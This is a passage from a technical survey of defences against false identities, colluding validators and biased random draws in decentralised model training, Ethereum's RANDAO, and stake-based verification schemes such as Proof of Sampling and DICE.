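Even an attacker who uses one identity at a time can escape a ban. Wong observed in *An Authentication Protocol in Web-computing* (2006) that volunteer computing projects often identified people by email or IP address, both of which are easy to fake. A volunteer rejected by the server could return under a new identity and keep the error rate high, as Sarmenta's formulas had already shown.

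Economists had already studied the same problem in online communities. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models players who meet at random in each period and choose whether to cooperate. Two cooperators gain 1 each, while a player who cheats a cooperator gains 2 and the victim loses 1. Full cooperation is stable if names are permanent, because everyone can punish a cheat in the next period, but if names are free, the cheat can avoid punishment by returning as a newcomer.

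Players could still enforce full cooperation by agreeing that a single act of cheating ends all cooperation forever, but then one malicious player or one honest mistake would be enough to end it. Friedman and Resnick proved that when a small share of players are malicious or make mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation than making newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have a good record. An entry fee would let the others trust newcomers immediately, but would exclude people who can't afford it.

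### Probation in BTARD

Gorbunov and colleagues proposed an admission rule of this kind, in which newcomers pay their dues in computation:

1. A new peer starts with an empty public record, and the others treat it as untrusted.
2. At every step, it computes a gradient from its public seed, then signs the gradient's hash and adds it to the record. The others leave this gradient out of the average.
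3. The draw sometimes picks the newcomer as a target. The validator recomputes the gradient and either approves the entry or invokes ACCUSE.
4. Once randomly drawn validators have approved T entries in an unbroken record, the newcomer becomes trusted. Its gradients now count, and it can combine other peers' gradient parts and act as a validator.
5. It must continue the record for as long as it takes part. If a single entry is missing or false, the others ban it. When it serves as a validator, it enters the hash it has recomputed for its target.

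The number of newcomers under consideration can't exceed half the number of trusted peers, so with sixteen trusted peers there are eight places. Any other newcomers wait in a queue. This limit stops an attacker from diluting the checks with many new names.

The rule satisfies some of Douceur's conditions. It tests all identities at every step, so a machine can't pass the test for one identity and then move on to the next. The draw chooses the vouchers, so an attacker with T accomplices can't simply have them approve a newcomer. The condition of equal resources remains a problem. Gorbunov and colleagues imagine a group of identical computers, fewer than half of which belong to attackers, but volunteers' machines differ widely. The rule also doesn't establish where the first trusted peers come from. Without them, there would be no validators and no places for newcomers, so someone has to choose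 the initial group.

They recommend making T large enough for the model to recover from an attack and make some progress before banned attackers can earn trust again. In their main experiments, a probation lasting 10 percent of the run would have been more than three times as long as the slowest recovery. With three attackers among sixteen peers, 1 percent would have been enough.

In a run of 25,000 steps, a probation of 10 percent lasts 2,500 steps, during which an honest newcomer contributes nothing to the model. If a night lasts many training steps, a volunteer who switches off the computer at night would never finish the probation, because the first missing entry breaks the record.

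### Splitting one machine between two identities

Suppose an attacker runs two newcomer identities, A and B, on one machine. A and B have different batches, so the attacker can't use one gradient for both. At each step, the machine computes A's gradient with probability p and B's with probability 1 − p (p here is not the catch probability). The other identity publishes a random hash so that its record has no gap.

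An honest validator who checks A at a random step finds a correct entry with probability p. A therefore passes T such checks with probability pᵀ, and B passes with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. The expected number of identities that become trusted is

pᵀ + (1 − p)ᵀ.

If T is 1, this always equals 1, so the attacker loses nothing by splitting the machine. If T is greater than 1 and the machine serves both identities, pᵀ is less than p and (1 − p)ᵀ is less than 1 − p, so the sum is less than 1. Splitting the machine evenly yields 0.25 trusted identities on average with T = 3 and only 0.002 with T = 10. The attacker does best by using the whole machine for one identity. By the same argument, an attacker with seven machines can't expect to gain more than seven trusted identities, however the attacker divides the work.

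### Validators who approve anything

This calculation counts only the approvals of honest validators. The peers don't know which validators are honest, so in practice the rule has to count every approval, including those that colluders give one another. The following calculations, which are not from the paper, show the difference this makes.

If a share δ of the trusted peers are colluders, a newcomer that computes a share p of its gradients passes each check with probability δ + (1 − δ)p. It becomes trusted with probability

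(δ + (1 − δ)p)ᵀ.

An identity with no computing behind it has p = 0 and passes with probability δᵀ. With seven colluders among sixteen trusted peers, that probability is about 1 in 12 for T = 3 and 1 in 3,900 for T = 10.

| Share of gradients computed | T = 3, honest approvals only | T = 3, every approval | T = 10, honest approvals only | T = 10, every approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
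| Half | 12.5% | 37% | 0.1% | 3.7% |
| None | 0% | 8.4% | 0% | 0.03% |

Splitting a machine evenly between two identities still leaves the attacker worse off. With T = 3, it yields 0.74 trusted identities on average, compared with slightly more than 1 when the attacker devotes the machine to one identity and leaves the other empty. But the attacker can keep registering empty identities for free, and each has the same chance of becoming trusted.

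Suppose the attacker fills all eight newcomer places with empty identities and replaces each one as soon as the peers ban it. There is one validator per step, and each newcomer is checked once every sixteen steps on average. With T = 3, an empty identity becomes trusted about every 39 steps and can then send false gradients for about 30 steps before an honest validator exposes it. With T = 10, an empty identity becomes trusted about once every 13,800 steps. With T = 17, the chance that any one empty identity becomes trusted is less than one in a million, so a moderately long probation largely keeps empty identities out while colluders remain a minority.

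Empty identities can also do harm without becoming trusted. In the same example, an honest validator exposes one about every 3.6 steps. ACCUSE then has all the other peers recompute the false entry's gradient, which increases everyone's work by about 28 percent. Because identities are free, the earlier limit of one accusation per colluder no longer applies. The attacker could also put thousands of names in the queue ahead of honest newcomers. A longer probation would not prevent the extra recomputation or the crowding of the queue.

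### Limits the authors acknowledge

Gorbunov and colleagues call the admission rule a heuristic and give no formal guarantee for it. Their experiments also used fixed groups, so they don't show how the rule works when peers join or return.

A lucky attacker may briefly obtain more trusted identities than the average. If one machine supports s identities equally, the probability that all of them pass T honest checks is s⁻ᵀˢ. For two identities and T = 10, that is about one in a million. An attacker who keeps trying might eventually gain a temporary majority and use it to ban honest peers, so the paper recommends increasing T until the probability is negligible. If colluding validators' approvals also count, the probability in the same example rises to about 1 in 740 with seven colluders among sixteen, so T has to be larger than the value calculated from the paper's formula.

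Colluders also save work by skipping their assigned checks. A colluding validator can approve its target and copy the target's published hash into its own record. With two validators per step, seven colluders among sixteen peers together save seven-eighths of one machine's work, almost enough to support an eighth identity. The honest peers therefore keep their majority only if the attackers' share of computing power stays somewhat below one half.

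A banned attacker can always serve another probation. According to the paper, this takes T × n/(m(1 − δ)) honest gradients on average, or 284 in the sixteen-peer example with one validator and T = 10. If every approval counts, it takes 160 steps. After probation, the attacker can send about 27 false gradients before the next ban, so it attacks in 9 to 14 percent of all steps. With a probation of 2,500 steps, it attacks in about 1 percent.

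Endless re-entry undermines the convergence proofs, which assume that each colluder can send only a limited number of false gradients in the entire run. Gorbunov and colleagues respond that a version with constant clipping trained nearly as well as ordinary averaging in their experiments. This result is somewhat reassuring, but the attackers in those experiments never re-entered.

Returning attackers may also misuse the power to remove others. Wong discussed a payment scheme in which volunteers had to "deposit" some computation before earning anything, and the server banned everyone in a group whose results disagreed. He warned that a saboteur could complete the deposit and then submit false results to drive out honest volunteers. BTARD's mutual-removal rule, ELIMINATE, allows a similar attack. Once seven colluders have used it to reduce nine honest peers to two, there is room for only one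 newcomer at a time, and the removed honest peers would have to compete with the attackers for that place.

### Proof of work as an entry cost

Requiring a puzzle for each new identity would make it harder to flood the queue. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) tests a puzzle that takes five seconds of processor time, which a new participant must solve before voting on a jointly trained model. At that rate, one processor core can create 1,000 identities in 83 minutes. In the tests, the puzzle worked less well than weighting votes by each participant's record.

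An entry puzzle also demands less effort per period the longer an identity lasts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Identity Creation* that an identity that takes effort K to create and lasts for T periods takes only K/T per period. Ordinary hash puzzles also favour attackers with fast hardware. Maleki and colleagues estimate that a high-end graphics card computes hashes about 3,500 times as fast as a processor core, and a specialized mining machine about 65 million times as fast.

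*Mitigation of Sybil-based Poisoning Attacks in Permissionless Decentralized Learning* (Mosqueda González, Hasan and Brunie, 2025) addresses both problems with the SyDeLP protocol. Participants train on private data, so validators can't recompute their updates. Instead, each participant must solve a new puzzle in every training round. The puzzle is a verifiable delay function, whose steps must run one after another, so extra processors don't speed it up. It depends on the participant's public key and update and on the latest block of a shared record, so one solution can't serve two identities and nobody can compute one far in advance.

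A filter then compares the updates and rejects those that lie far from the rest. Acceptance makes a participant's next puzzle easier, and rejection makes it harder, up to the original difficulty. This reduces the work for honest participants, but an attacker can submit acceptable updates to get easier puzzles, then use the saved computing power to add more identities.

The size of the discount limits how far this can go. Suppose an attacker can solve P puzzles of full difficulty per round and starts with P identities. If each accepted update reduces the difficulty by a fraction s, the attacker can afford sP new identities in the next round. After R rounds it has P + (R − 1)sP identities. To limit this total to αP, where α is a number the designers choose, they set

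s = (α − 1)/(R − 1),

and the difficulty after Φ accepted updates is (1 − s)^Φ times the original. With 100 rounds and α = 2, an honest participant's puzzles become 40 percent easier after 50 accepted updates, while an attacker can at most double its identities. If the filter can handle β malicious participants, the protocol is safe only if αP ≤ β. For β = 40, the attacker must start with no more than 20 identities.

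Mosqueda González and colleagues tested SyDeLP by having 100 participants train models to recognize spam text messages over 100 rounds. Thirty-three were malicious, below the filter's limit of 40. The attackers reversed their updates, sent random ones or trained on false labels. They all sent the same update in one set of tests and different updates in the other. SyDeLP performed about as well as training without attackers in most cases, and better overall than two earlier defences that look for suspiciously similar updates. But when the attackers trained on false labels and sent different updates, every defence failed, and the models' F1 score, a measure of how well they identified spam, was close to zero.

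These results show how well the filter works, but not whether the puzzles keep out false identities, because the number of malicious participants was fixed. The researchers left the attack with accumulating discounts to future work. The filter failed with fewer attackers than it was supposed to handle, so limiting the number of identities isn't always enough. Any false updates that pass the filter also make their senders' puzzles easier.

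Maleki and colleagues measured how well a similar puzzle limits the number of identities. Each identity had to solve a delay function on its own key and a fresh random value before a shared deadline. In a two-second window, a 24-core laptop could keep at most 24 identities active. When identities only had to sign a message, one core supported about 80,000. The fastest known processor solves the delay function only two to eight times as fast as the ordinary machines they compared it with.

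Delay functions therefore restrict an attacker to a few identities per core, but cores are cheap. The lowest cloud price that Maleki and colleagues found was about 1.6 cents per core-hour. At that price, an attacker could rent 41 cores for about 66 cents an hour. With one identity per core, it would exceed the filter's limit in the spam experiment. It wouldn't have to train a model, since it could send random updates. BTARD's probation requires correct gradients, so each identity needs hardware that can keep up with the training. But an attacker whose graphics card is ten times as fast as the slowest volunteer's can still support about ten identities.

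## Withheld reveals in Ethereum's random number generator, 2018–2026

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency by market value, has used a random number generator called RANDAO since September 2022 to decide who adds each new block of transactions to the chain. Contributors to RANDAO can withhold their values and keep their places. *Forking the RANDAO* (Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues, 2025) traces public discussion of this weakness back to 2018. The participants have deposited roughly $80 billion, according to *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026), so RANDAO is a large live test of shared randomness.

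### How Ethereum produces the number

Each participant deposits, or stakes, at least 32 units of Ethereum's currency. Ethereum calls these participants validators, but this section calls them stakers to distinguish them from the validators that check gradients. Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots, and 32 slots make an epoch of 6.4 minutes. Each slot has one proposer, a staker who may publish a block and earn a reward. If the proposer publishes nothing, the slot stays empty and the chain continues with the next slot.

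Every block also contains a contribution to RANDAO. The proposer signs the current epoch number with its private key, hashes the signature, and XORs the hash into a running value. eth2book's *Randomness*, a chapter of an online handbook on Ethereum's design, compares this to passing a deck of cards around a table, with each player shuffling it in turn.

The signature scheme, BLS, allows only one valid signature for each key and message, so a proposer can't try out different contributions. Nobody else can compute the signature in advance, so the proposer's public key works like a commitment made long before the draw.

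The random value at the end of an epoch determines the 32 proposers of the epoch after next and the committees that vote on blocks. Each staker's chance of being selected as a proposer is proportional to its stake. The one-epoch gap gives everyone time to prepare.

### Choosing among 2ᵏ outcomes

A proposer can only choose whether to publish its block or skip it. Skipping usually gains it nothing, because an honest proposer later in the epoch will mix in a value it can't predict. This doesn't hold for the last slot, because no proposer in the epoch follows it.

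Suppose one attacker holds the last two slots of an epoch. In an example shortened to four bits, the running value is 0110, and the attacker's two contributions are 1011 and 0101. The attacker has four options:

| Blocks published | Final value |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0110 |
| Only the first | 1101 |
| Only the second | 0011 |
| Both | 1000 |

An attacker who holds the last k slots of an epoch can choose among 2ᵏ random values by publishing or withholding each block. It can work out the future proposers for each value before it publishes anything, then pick the value it likes best. It loses the rewards for the blocks it skips.

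RANDAO in effect treats a missing contribution as zero, a rule Chor and colleagues considered for missing strings in 1985. Cleve's theorem makes some bias unavoidable only when half the parties may collude, but much smaller groups can bias RANDAO because honest stakers cannot reconstruct a missing signature.

The same freedom would considerably weaken gradient checking. Suppose the sixteen peers of the earlier examples used a generator like RANDAO to draw one validator and one target, and seven colluders all sent false gradients in the same step. A single draw exposes a colluder with probability c = 0.26. If the colluders can choose among 2ᵏ independent draws, one of them is caught only if every draw would expose a colluder, which has probability c^(2ᵏ).

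| Final contributions the colluders control | Draws to choose from | Chance that a colluder is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 26% |
| 1 | 2 | 7% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.002% |

If the peers contribute in a random order, the colluders go last in 7 of 16 steps, and their average risk over all steps falls from 26 to 17 percent. They can do much better if they know the order before they commit to their gradients, because they could then cheat only when they hold the last two places. That happens about once in six steps, and their risk each time is at most 0.5 percent.

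This illustration assumes that silence costs nothing. BTARD's ban on peers who abort the draw attaches a cost to it.

### Small gains on average

Wahrstätter (2023), in *Selfish Mixing and RANDAO Manipulation*, calculated what a real staker could have gained. Lido, the largest staking organization, held the last eight slots of epoch 184869 and published all eight blocks. Two epochs later it had seven slots. Starting from the chain state just before those eight slots, Wahrstätter applied Ethereum's rules to all 256 combinations of published and skipped blocks. In the best combination, Lido would have skipped four blocks and received 16 slots, which is 12 after subtracting the four skipped, instead of seven.

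Such opportunities are rare. Lido held the last eight slots only twice between September 2022 and mid-2023, the period Wahrstätter examined. The simulation for Coinbase, which had 7 to 8 percent of the stake, covered every epoch in the first week of July 2023 in which Coinbase held at least the last two slots. The best choices would have given Coinbase seven more slots that week than the expected 3,528.

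*Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (Alpturer and Weinberg, 2024) computes the best long-run strategy for an attacker who only skips its own blocks. The strategy scores each outcome as the number of slots gained in the epoch being influenced, minus the blocks skipped, plus the future value of the new final slots, which allow further manipulation. A greedy attacker would only maximize its slots in that epoch. Alpturer and Weinberg found the future values by starting with arbitrary ones, then repeatedly calculating the average result and improving the values until they stopped changing, which took fewer than ten rounds.

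An attacker with 20 percent of the stake can get at most 20.68 percent of the slots, or about a fifth of a slot per epoch more than its share. In four out of five epochs, someone else proposes the last block and the attacker has no choice to make. Holding the last slot is worth only 0.9 slots, because most draws give the attacker close to its average of 6.4 and it has to give up a block to take the alternative. Each further outcome adds less, because the best of many draws is only slightly better than the best of a few. Holding the last eight slots offers 128 times as many outcomes as holding only the last one, but is worth only about five times as much.

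### Removing other proposers' blocks

Nagy and colleagues found that an attacker can also remove honest contributions. Number the slots of an epoch from 0 to 31, and suppose the attacker holds slot 30 and the first slot of the next epoch, while an honest staker holds slot 31. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker builds its block for slot 30 but keeps it secret. Its own stakers vote for that block.
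2. The honest proposer of slot 31 doesn't see the secret block, so it builds on the block from slot 29, and the honest stakers vote for its block.
3. In the next slot, the attacker publishes the secret block together with a new block on top of it.
4. If the attacker's branch has more votes, the other stakers switch to it. The honest block drops out of the chain, and so does its contribution to RANDAO.

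An attacker with a share α of the stake collects 2α of the votes over two slots, plus a temporary bonus of 0.4 that Ethereum gives a block published on time. The honest branch has 1 − α. The attack works if 2α + 0.4 ≥ 1 − α, so α must be at least 20 percent. Attackers with less stake can succeed if they hold more slots before the honest block.

The attacker has to hide its block before it knows the honest contribution. If that contribution turns out to be favourable, the attacker can leave it in place and abandon the hidden block, losing one slot.

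Nagy and colleagues calculated near-optimal strategies that combine this attack with skipping. The table compares them with skipping alone.

| Share of the stake | Share of slots with skipping alone | Share of slots with skipping and forking |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.05% | 5.05% |
| 10% | 10.19% | 10.19% |
| 20% | 20.68% | 20.96% |
| 30% | 31.45% | 32.84% |
| 40% | 42.62% | 47.49% |

An attacker needs 46.2 percent of the stake to get half of all slots if it only skips its own blocks, and 42.0 percent if it also forks. With 30 percent, it would manipulate the result in 38 percent of epochs. In a training run, the closest equivalent to forking would be cutting off honest peers' connections while they reveal their strings.

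### Large gains for a chosen target

These averages count every slot equally. Sometimes a staker wants one particular slot, for example because a valuable sale will take place then. It then needs only one of its 2ᵏ outcomes to include that slot, and the chance of this is

1 − (1 − α)^(2ᵏ).

An attacker with 25 percent of the stake and the last two slots of an epoch can raise its chance of obtaining a particular slot from 25 to 68 percent. When Wahrstätter simulated this case with real data, the attacker could have obtained any one of 23 of the 32 slots, close to the 22 that the formula predicts.

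Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy (2025), in *Slot a la carte*, extended this to attacks that begin several epochs before the target slot. The attacker waits until it holds useful slots near the end of an epoch, then uses its choices to obtain useful slots in later epochs, until it can determine who gets the target slot. Their summary, *RANDAO target slot attack analysis*, reports that a coalition with 33 percent of the stake would secure a chosen slot 99.5 percent of the time. A coalition with 28 percent, about the share of the largest staking pool at the time, would succeed 65 percent of the time.

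The attacker with 28 percent of the stake can choose among an average of 24 outcomes per epoch. It skips about 1.1 of its own blocks and removes 0.5 honest ones, and the extra slots it wins make up for the losses. If it could always choose among 24 outcomes in the decisive epoch, it would succeed more than 99.9 percent of the time. The actual rate is presumably lower because the number of outcomes varies and is sometimes very small. These figures come from simulations, and the published studies report no such attack on the live network.

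Uneven rewards also make manipulating the randomness more profitable. Alpturer and colleagues modelled a staker that receives a bonus worth ten blocks whenever it publishes at least five in a row. Such a bonus could come from manipulating a price feed. With 30 percent of the stake, the best strategy then earns about 10 percent more than honest behaviour, compared with 5 percent when every block pays the same. They describe the bonus as an illustration, not an estimate.

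Colluders in gradient checking also have a specific target, any draw that misses all of them. The small average gains of Ethereum's stakers are therefore a poor guide to how much colluders could gain from a similar generator.

### The search for manipulation

Nagy and colleagues searched Ethereum's records from September 2022 to October 2024 for signs of manipulation. They identified 12,883 epochs in which Lido published all its final blocks although skipping at least one would have been to its advantage. In 80 other epochs, Lido missed at least one of its final slots. If it had done so on purpose, it should have received more slots than usual two epochs later. It received 746, slightly fewer than the 752 expected by chance. The results for Coinbase were similar, and seven large stakers also received about as many slots as expected by chance when they published everything. Alpturer and Weinberg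 separately found no unusual rate of missed blocks at the ends of epochs.

These tests could detect systematic manipulation but would probably miss an occasional case. A staker that skips a block never publishes its signature, so nobody else can compute the outcome it avoided or tell a deliberate skip from a network failure. Removing an honest block leaves better evidence, because that block's contribution is public.

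The stakers' restraint may not carry over to anonymous volunteers. Lido consists of about 30 independent operators who would have to coordinate, and Coinbase has a reputation to protect. Stakers can also sell their influence. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents PayToBias, an on-chain program that auctions a proposer's choice. The proposer publishes its k contributions early so that bidders can compute all 2ᵏ outcomes. It then has an incentive to produce the outcome with the highest total bids. If a training network took its random numbers from a blockchain, colluders could try to buy a favourable draw without holding any stake.

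### Delaying the result

One remedy is to use the verifiable delay functions described earlier to keep the result hidden until it is too late to withhold a reveal. These functions are slow to compute, but anyone can check their output quickly. A common design repeatedly squares a number, keeping the remainder after division by a large n whose factors nobody knows.

Ethereum could run the final RANDAO value through such a function and use the output to pick proposers. The last k proposers could still produce 2ᵏ different values, but they would have to decide which blocks to publish before they knew which proposers any of those values would pick.

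A delay function works even if most participants collude, as long as at least one contribution is honest. In an online summary of *Forking the RANDAO*, Nagy and colleagues cite a proof that fair coin tosses with a dishonest majority require delay functions. Setting the length of the delay requires an assumption about how much faster an attacker's hardware could be. Maleki and colleagues reported a range of speed advantages that reached eight times. An attacker with the last eight slots has about 96 seconds to decide, so if its hardware were eight times as fast as everyone else's, the delay would have to last nearly 13 minutes on ordinary machines. That is twice the time Ethereum leaves between fixing the value and using it.

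A training group could use a shorter delay. If peers had five seconds to reveal their strings, a 40-second delay would be enough by the same calculation. That is the time taken by between one and two steps in the language-model experiment by Gorbunov and colleagues. Training could continue during the delay, but a cheater would stay in the group slightly longer.

### Signing as a group

Another remedy is to make each member's contribution replaceable. In a threshold signature scheme, the members of a group jointly create a signing key, and each holds only a share of it. Any t members can sign a message together, and the signature is the same whichever t members sign. The group signs each round's number, and the signature, usually hashed, serves as the random value. A member who refuses to sign changes nothing if t others sign. The public beacon drand, which several organizations run together,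 works this way.

As with secret sharing, with a threshold of nine among sixteen peers, nine honest peers can finish the draw without help from seven colluders. If colluders reach the threshold, for instance by adding false identities, they can compute the values of all future rounds in advance, and nobody else will notice. A higher threshold makes this harder but makes the draw easier to block.

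banri, vita and Hiro, in *Unpredictable RANDAO*, propose that committees of 16 stakers produce Ethereum's contributions in this way, with a threshold of 11. Proposers could still skip blocks, but they couldn't calculate several contributions ahead. By the researchers' count, this reduces the choices from 2ᵏ to k + 1, or from 256 to nine for an attacker with eight final slots. In a training group with the same threshold, seven colluders among sixteen peers could stop the draw, because only nine honest signers would remain.

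Nagy and colleagues consider threshold schemes promising because Ethereum already relies on an honest majority. However, the only suitable stake-weighted version they knew of couldn't handle Ethereum's roughly one million stakers. A group of 16 or 64 peers wouldn't have that problem, but it would have to distribute new key shares as peers joined and left.

### Penalties for silence

Alpturer and colleagues designed a fine for missing any of an epoch's last eight slots. The fine rises towards the end of the epoch and with the number of missed slots. With a basic amount κ, missing only the last slot costs 1.125κ, and missing all eight costs 9κ. For attackers with 5 to 10 percent of the stake, they calculated how large κ must be to make honest behaviour at least nearly as profitable as any manipulation. The required κ increases with the attacker's stake and with the unevenness of the rewards.

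Honest stakers would sometimes have to pay the fine too, because they accidentally miss 1 to 2 percent of their slots. A fine based on ordinary block rewards also may not deter someone who wants a single, unusually valuable slot. Longer epochs would reduce the average gain, because each epoch would contain more blocks while the final slots would influence the result no more than before. Proposers could still choose whether to withhold a reveal.

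### What Ethereum has changed

By late 2026, Ethereum had adopted none of these remedies. In October, Alpturer and colleagues still described the same generator with 32-slot epochs. The Ethereum Foundation's *Hegota Upgrade EIP Proposal Timelines* (2025) lists the main features of Fusaka, which is already in use, and Glamsterdam, the next upgrade. None of these features changes RANDAO. In July 2026, Kim reported in *Post-Quantum EIPs for Hegota* that Glamsterdam was still on test networks and likely to be late.

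*EIP-7998* (La Rocca and Aryaethn, 2025) would have each proposer contribute a signature over the slot number and the previous epoch's random value instead of the epoch number. Each contribution would then be the output of a verifiable random function, and even its owner couldn't compute it epochs in advance. *RANDAO Breaks at L* says the change would eliminate the attack by the last proposer. That seems too optimistic, because the last proposer could still compute its contribution and withhold it.

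In July, developers discussed *EIP-8321* (2026), a proposal by Wedderburn, Wagner and colleagues meant to protect RANDAO against quantum computers. An attacker with a quantum computer could derive stakers' private keys from their public keys and so predict the honest contributions. The attacker could then choose among 2ᵏ outcomes with any k slots in an epoch, not just the last k.

The proposal replaces signatures with a chain of hashes, an idea Ethereum's designers had considered before settling on BLS. A staker picks a secret number, hashes it about 65,000 times in a row and registers the final hash. With each block, the staker reveals the previous link in the chain, and other stakers hash that link once to check it. As of July, the proposal was a draft that required a network-wide upgrade with no fixed date. Wedderburn and colleagues state that it leaves the bias unchanged, since a proposer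 could still withhold its value by giving up its block.

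## Stakes, fines and referees for random checks, 2024–2026

Ethereum's stakers have money at risk, whereas a BTARD peer that cheats loses only its identity. Since 2024, several designs for AI computation have required participants to deposit a stake, some or all of which they forfeit if a random check exposes a false result.

Gorbunov and colleagues wanted BTARD to withstand peers who cheat for any reason. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) set a weaker goal in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*: some cheats may get through, but nobody can earn more by cheating than by doing the work. They consider this goal realistic because nobody has found a way to verify training completely that takes less computation than repeating it.

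### How large the fine must be

Suppose a peer gains G from a false gradient, for example the cost of the computation it skipped, and pays a fine S if a validator exposes it. If the catch probability is p, the expected fine is pS, the same product that *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) uses for a cheat's expected loss. Cheating doesn't pay if

pS > G.

In a large group, p is about m(1 − δ)/n, so the fine has to satisfy

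S > G × n/m × 1/(1 − δ).

Colluders therefore raise the necessary fine by a factor of 1/(1 − δ). If a gradient costs one cent to compute and one validator checks sixteen peers, a fine of just over 16 cents deters a lone cheat. With seven colluders, the fine must exceed 27 cents.

Honest peers may also have to pay fines, because rounding differences can make correct work fail a check. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for verifying outsourced training, notes that deposits can deter cheating only if checks reject false work more often than honest work. Even if only one check in a hundred wrongly fails, an honest peer among sixteen would pay the fine about 16 times in a run of 25,000 steps.

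Deposits also make false identities expensive. With a $100 deposit per identity, an attacker needs $4,100 to register 41 peers, whereas the processor cores for 41 delay-function puzzles cost about 66 cents an hour. If the draw picks participants in proportion to their stakes, splitting one deposit among many names gains nothing, and δ becomes the colluders' share of the total stake. But an attacker who avoids detection gets the deposit back, and volunteers without spare money can't join.

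### Proof of Sampling

Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, applied this reasoning to inference, which means running a finished model for users. One participant, the asserter, does each job, and others sometimes repeat it:

1. The asserter submits a result. An honest one has spent C on computing it.
2. With probability q, the network starts a challenge. Otherwise it accepts the result and pays the asserter R.
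3. In a challenge, the network picks k validators at random to do the same job.
4. If all the results agree, the asserter receives R and the validators share a reward V.
5. If they disagree, the participants settle the dispute by a two-thirds vote, and whoever submitted a false result loses a stake of S.

With one validator, and colluders holding a share δ of the network, the asserter and its accomplices together receive:

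| Event | Probability | If the asserter is honest | If the asserter cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| No challenge | 1 − q | R − C | R |
| The validator is an accomplice | qδ | R − C + V | R + V |
| The validator is honest | q(1 − δ) | R − C | −S |

An accomplice earns V without working because the asserter gives it the answer. Comparing the two columns shows that honesty pays better if

q > C / ((1 − δ)(R + S)).

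This is the earlier condition with the lost reward added to the fine. In Zhang and Wang's example, R is 1.2 times the cost of the job, S is 150 times the cost, and colluders hold 10 percent of the network. The network then needs to challenge only 0.735 percent of jobs, or about 1.2 percent if colluders hold 44 percent.

Their main theorem covers any number of validators and any gain from cheating. It gives the condition for a unique Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody can benefit by changing strategy alone, with everyone honest:

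R + qS − (1 − q)U₁ − C + (1 − δᵏ − (1 − δ)ᵏ)qC > qδᵏ(U₂ + S − V).

Here U₁ is the cheat's payoff if there is no challenge, and U₂ is the payoff if there is a challenge but all k validators are accomplices. Setting k = 1, U₁ = R and U₂ = R + V gives the simpler condition above.

The theorem assumes that the asserter controls a fixed share of the network and can't influence the draw of validators, and that each validator is an accomplice with probability δ, independently of the others. One honest validator is enough to expose a false result, and any accomplices drawn with it then report the asserter too, because they would lose their own stakes by lying. The vote that settles disputes must also be correct, which requires that there be too few colluders to control or block it.

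The example leaves out the benefit a cheat might get from the false result itself. U₁ could include that benefit, but Zhang and Wang set U₁ equal to the ordinary reward. Zhao and colleagues also object that rare checks require large stakes and catch few individual cheats. With the numbers above, a single false result has a 99.3 percent chance of going undetected.

Both authors have a commercial interest in the method. They worked at Hyperbolic Labs, and Zhang is its co-founder and chief executive. Hyperbolic markets Proof of Sampling as a practical way to verify AI inference and offers it to services on EigenLayer, a platform that lets them draw on the security of Ethereum stakes.

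### Validators who approve without checking

If fines stop people from cheating, validators have little reason to check. A lazy validator approves everything, skips the computation, and is almost always right. According to *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020), Luu and colleagues named this the verifier's dilemma after observing that checking other people's blocks took miners time and earned them nothing.

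Zhao and colleagues proved that if validators can report only success or failure, honest work and honest checking can't both be part of a stable arrangement. If everyone is honest, every check ends in success, so a validator can report success without doing the check and save the money it would have spent.

Paying for each discovered fraud doesn't solve this. If the bounty is 100 times the cost of a check, checking pays only when about one result in a hundred is false. Zhang and Wang calculated that in a rival design with voluntary checks and a net bounty of 100 times the cost, cheats and validators reach an equilibrium in which 0.98 percent of results are false and undetected. At that rate, someone who makes 50 requests a day would receive a false answer about every two days.

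One remedy is to plant errors. In TrueBit, a system for outsourcing computation that Teutsch and Reitwießner (2019) describe in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, workers must submit a wrong answer about once in a thousand jobs. A validator who finds one wins a jackpot, which must be at least 1,000 times the cost of a check to make regular checking worthwhile. Landis (2023) points out in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* that if only certain participants make planted errors, validators may check only their work. Someone also has to cover the fines for these errors. In training, a planted false gradient would harm the model unless the peers removed it.

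Zhao and colleagues avoid that harm by planting unusual but valid work. In their system, one trainer does the entire training job in many stages and publishes a hash of the weights after each. In some stages, called flags, the trainer uses one of two alternative random seeds. Flags are as useful as the other stages, but a validator can reliably identify one only by repeating the computation. Five validators check the same randomly chosen stages. Each earns a reward for every correctly identified flag and pays twice that amount for every wrong report.

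A dishonest trainer can label a false stage as a flag. An honest validator tries the normal seed, then one of the two flag seeds. If neither fits, it assumes the stage used the other flag seed, because cheating is so rare that another test isn't worth running. It therefore agrees with the false label half the time. The trainer passes if at least three of the five validators agree with its label, so a checked false stage has a 1/2 chance of exposure. One accomplice among the validators reduces this to 5/16, and two reduce it to 1/8.

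Keeping the same deterrent against two accomplices takes four times as many checks. If a single honest report were enough, only about 1.7 times as many would be needed with 40 percent of validators colluding. In tests on small image classifiers with 1,000 stages, each of the five validators checked 50 stages, which took about 6 percent of the training time, or about 30 percent for all five.

Another approach is to make validators prove that they did the computation. In *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking inference, each validator commits to its own intermediate values before a verifiable random function selects which of those values it must reveal. A gradient validator could similarly publish a hash of the gradient joined to its own identifier. This would stop a lazy validator from copying the target's published hash, because it would need the gradient itself, but a colluding validator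 could still get the gradient from the target.

### DICE

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, combine stakes, random assignment and voting in a system for adapting existing models to private data. Validators can't repeat the training because they don't have the data. They score each update on a shared test set instead, and the system has to make sure they score and combine the updates correctly. A round of checking works as follows:

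1. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, splits the checking into subtasks. Sixteen unsplit updates produce 31 subtasks: 16 to score the updates and 15 to combine them in pairs.
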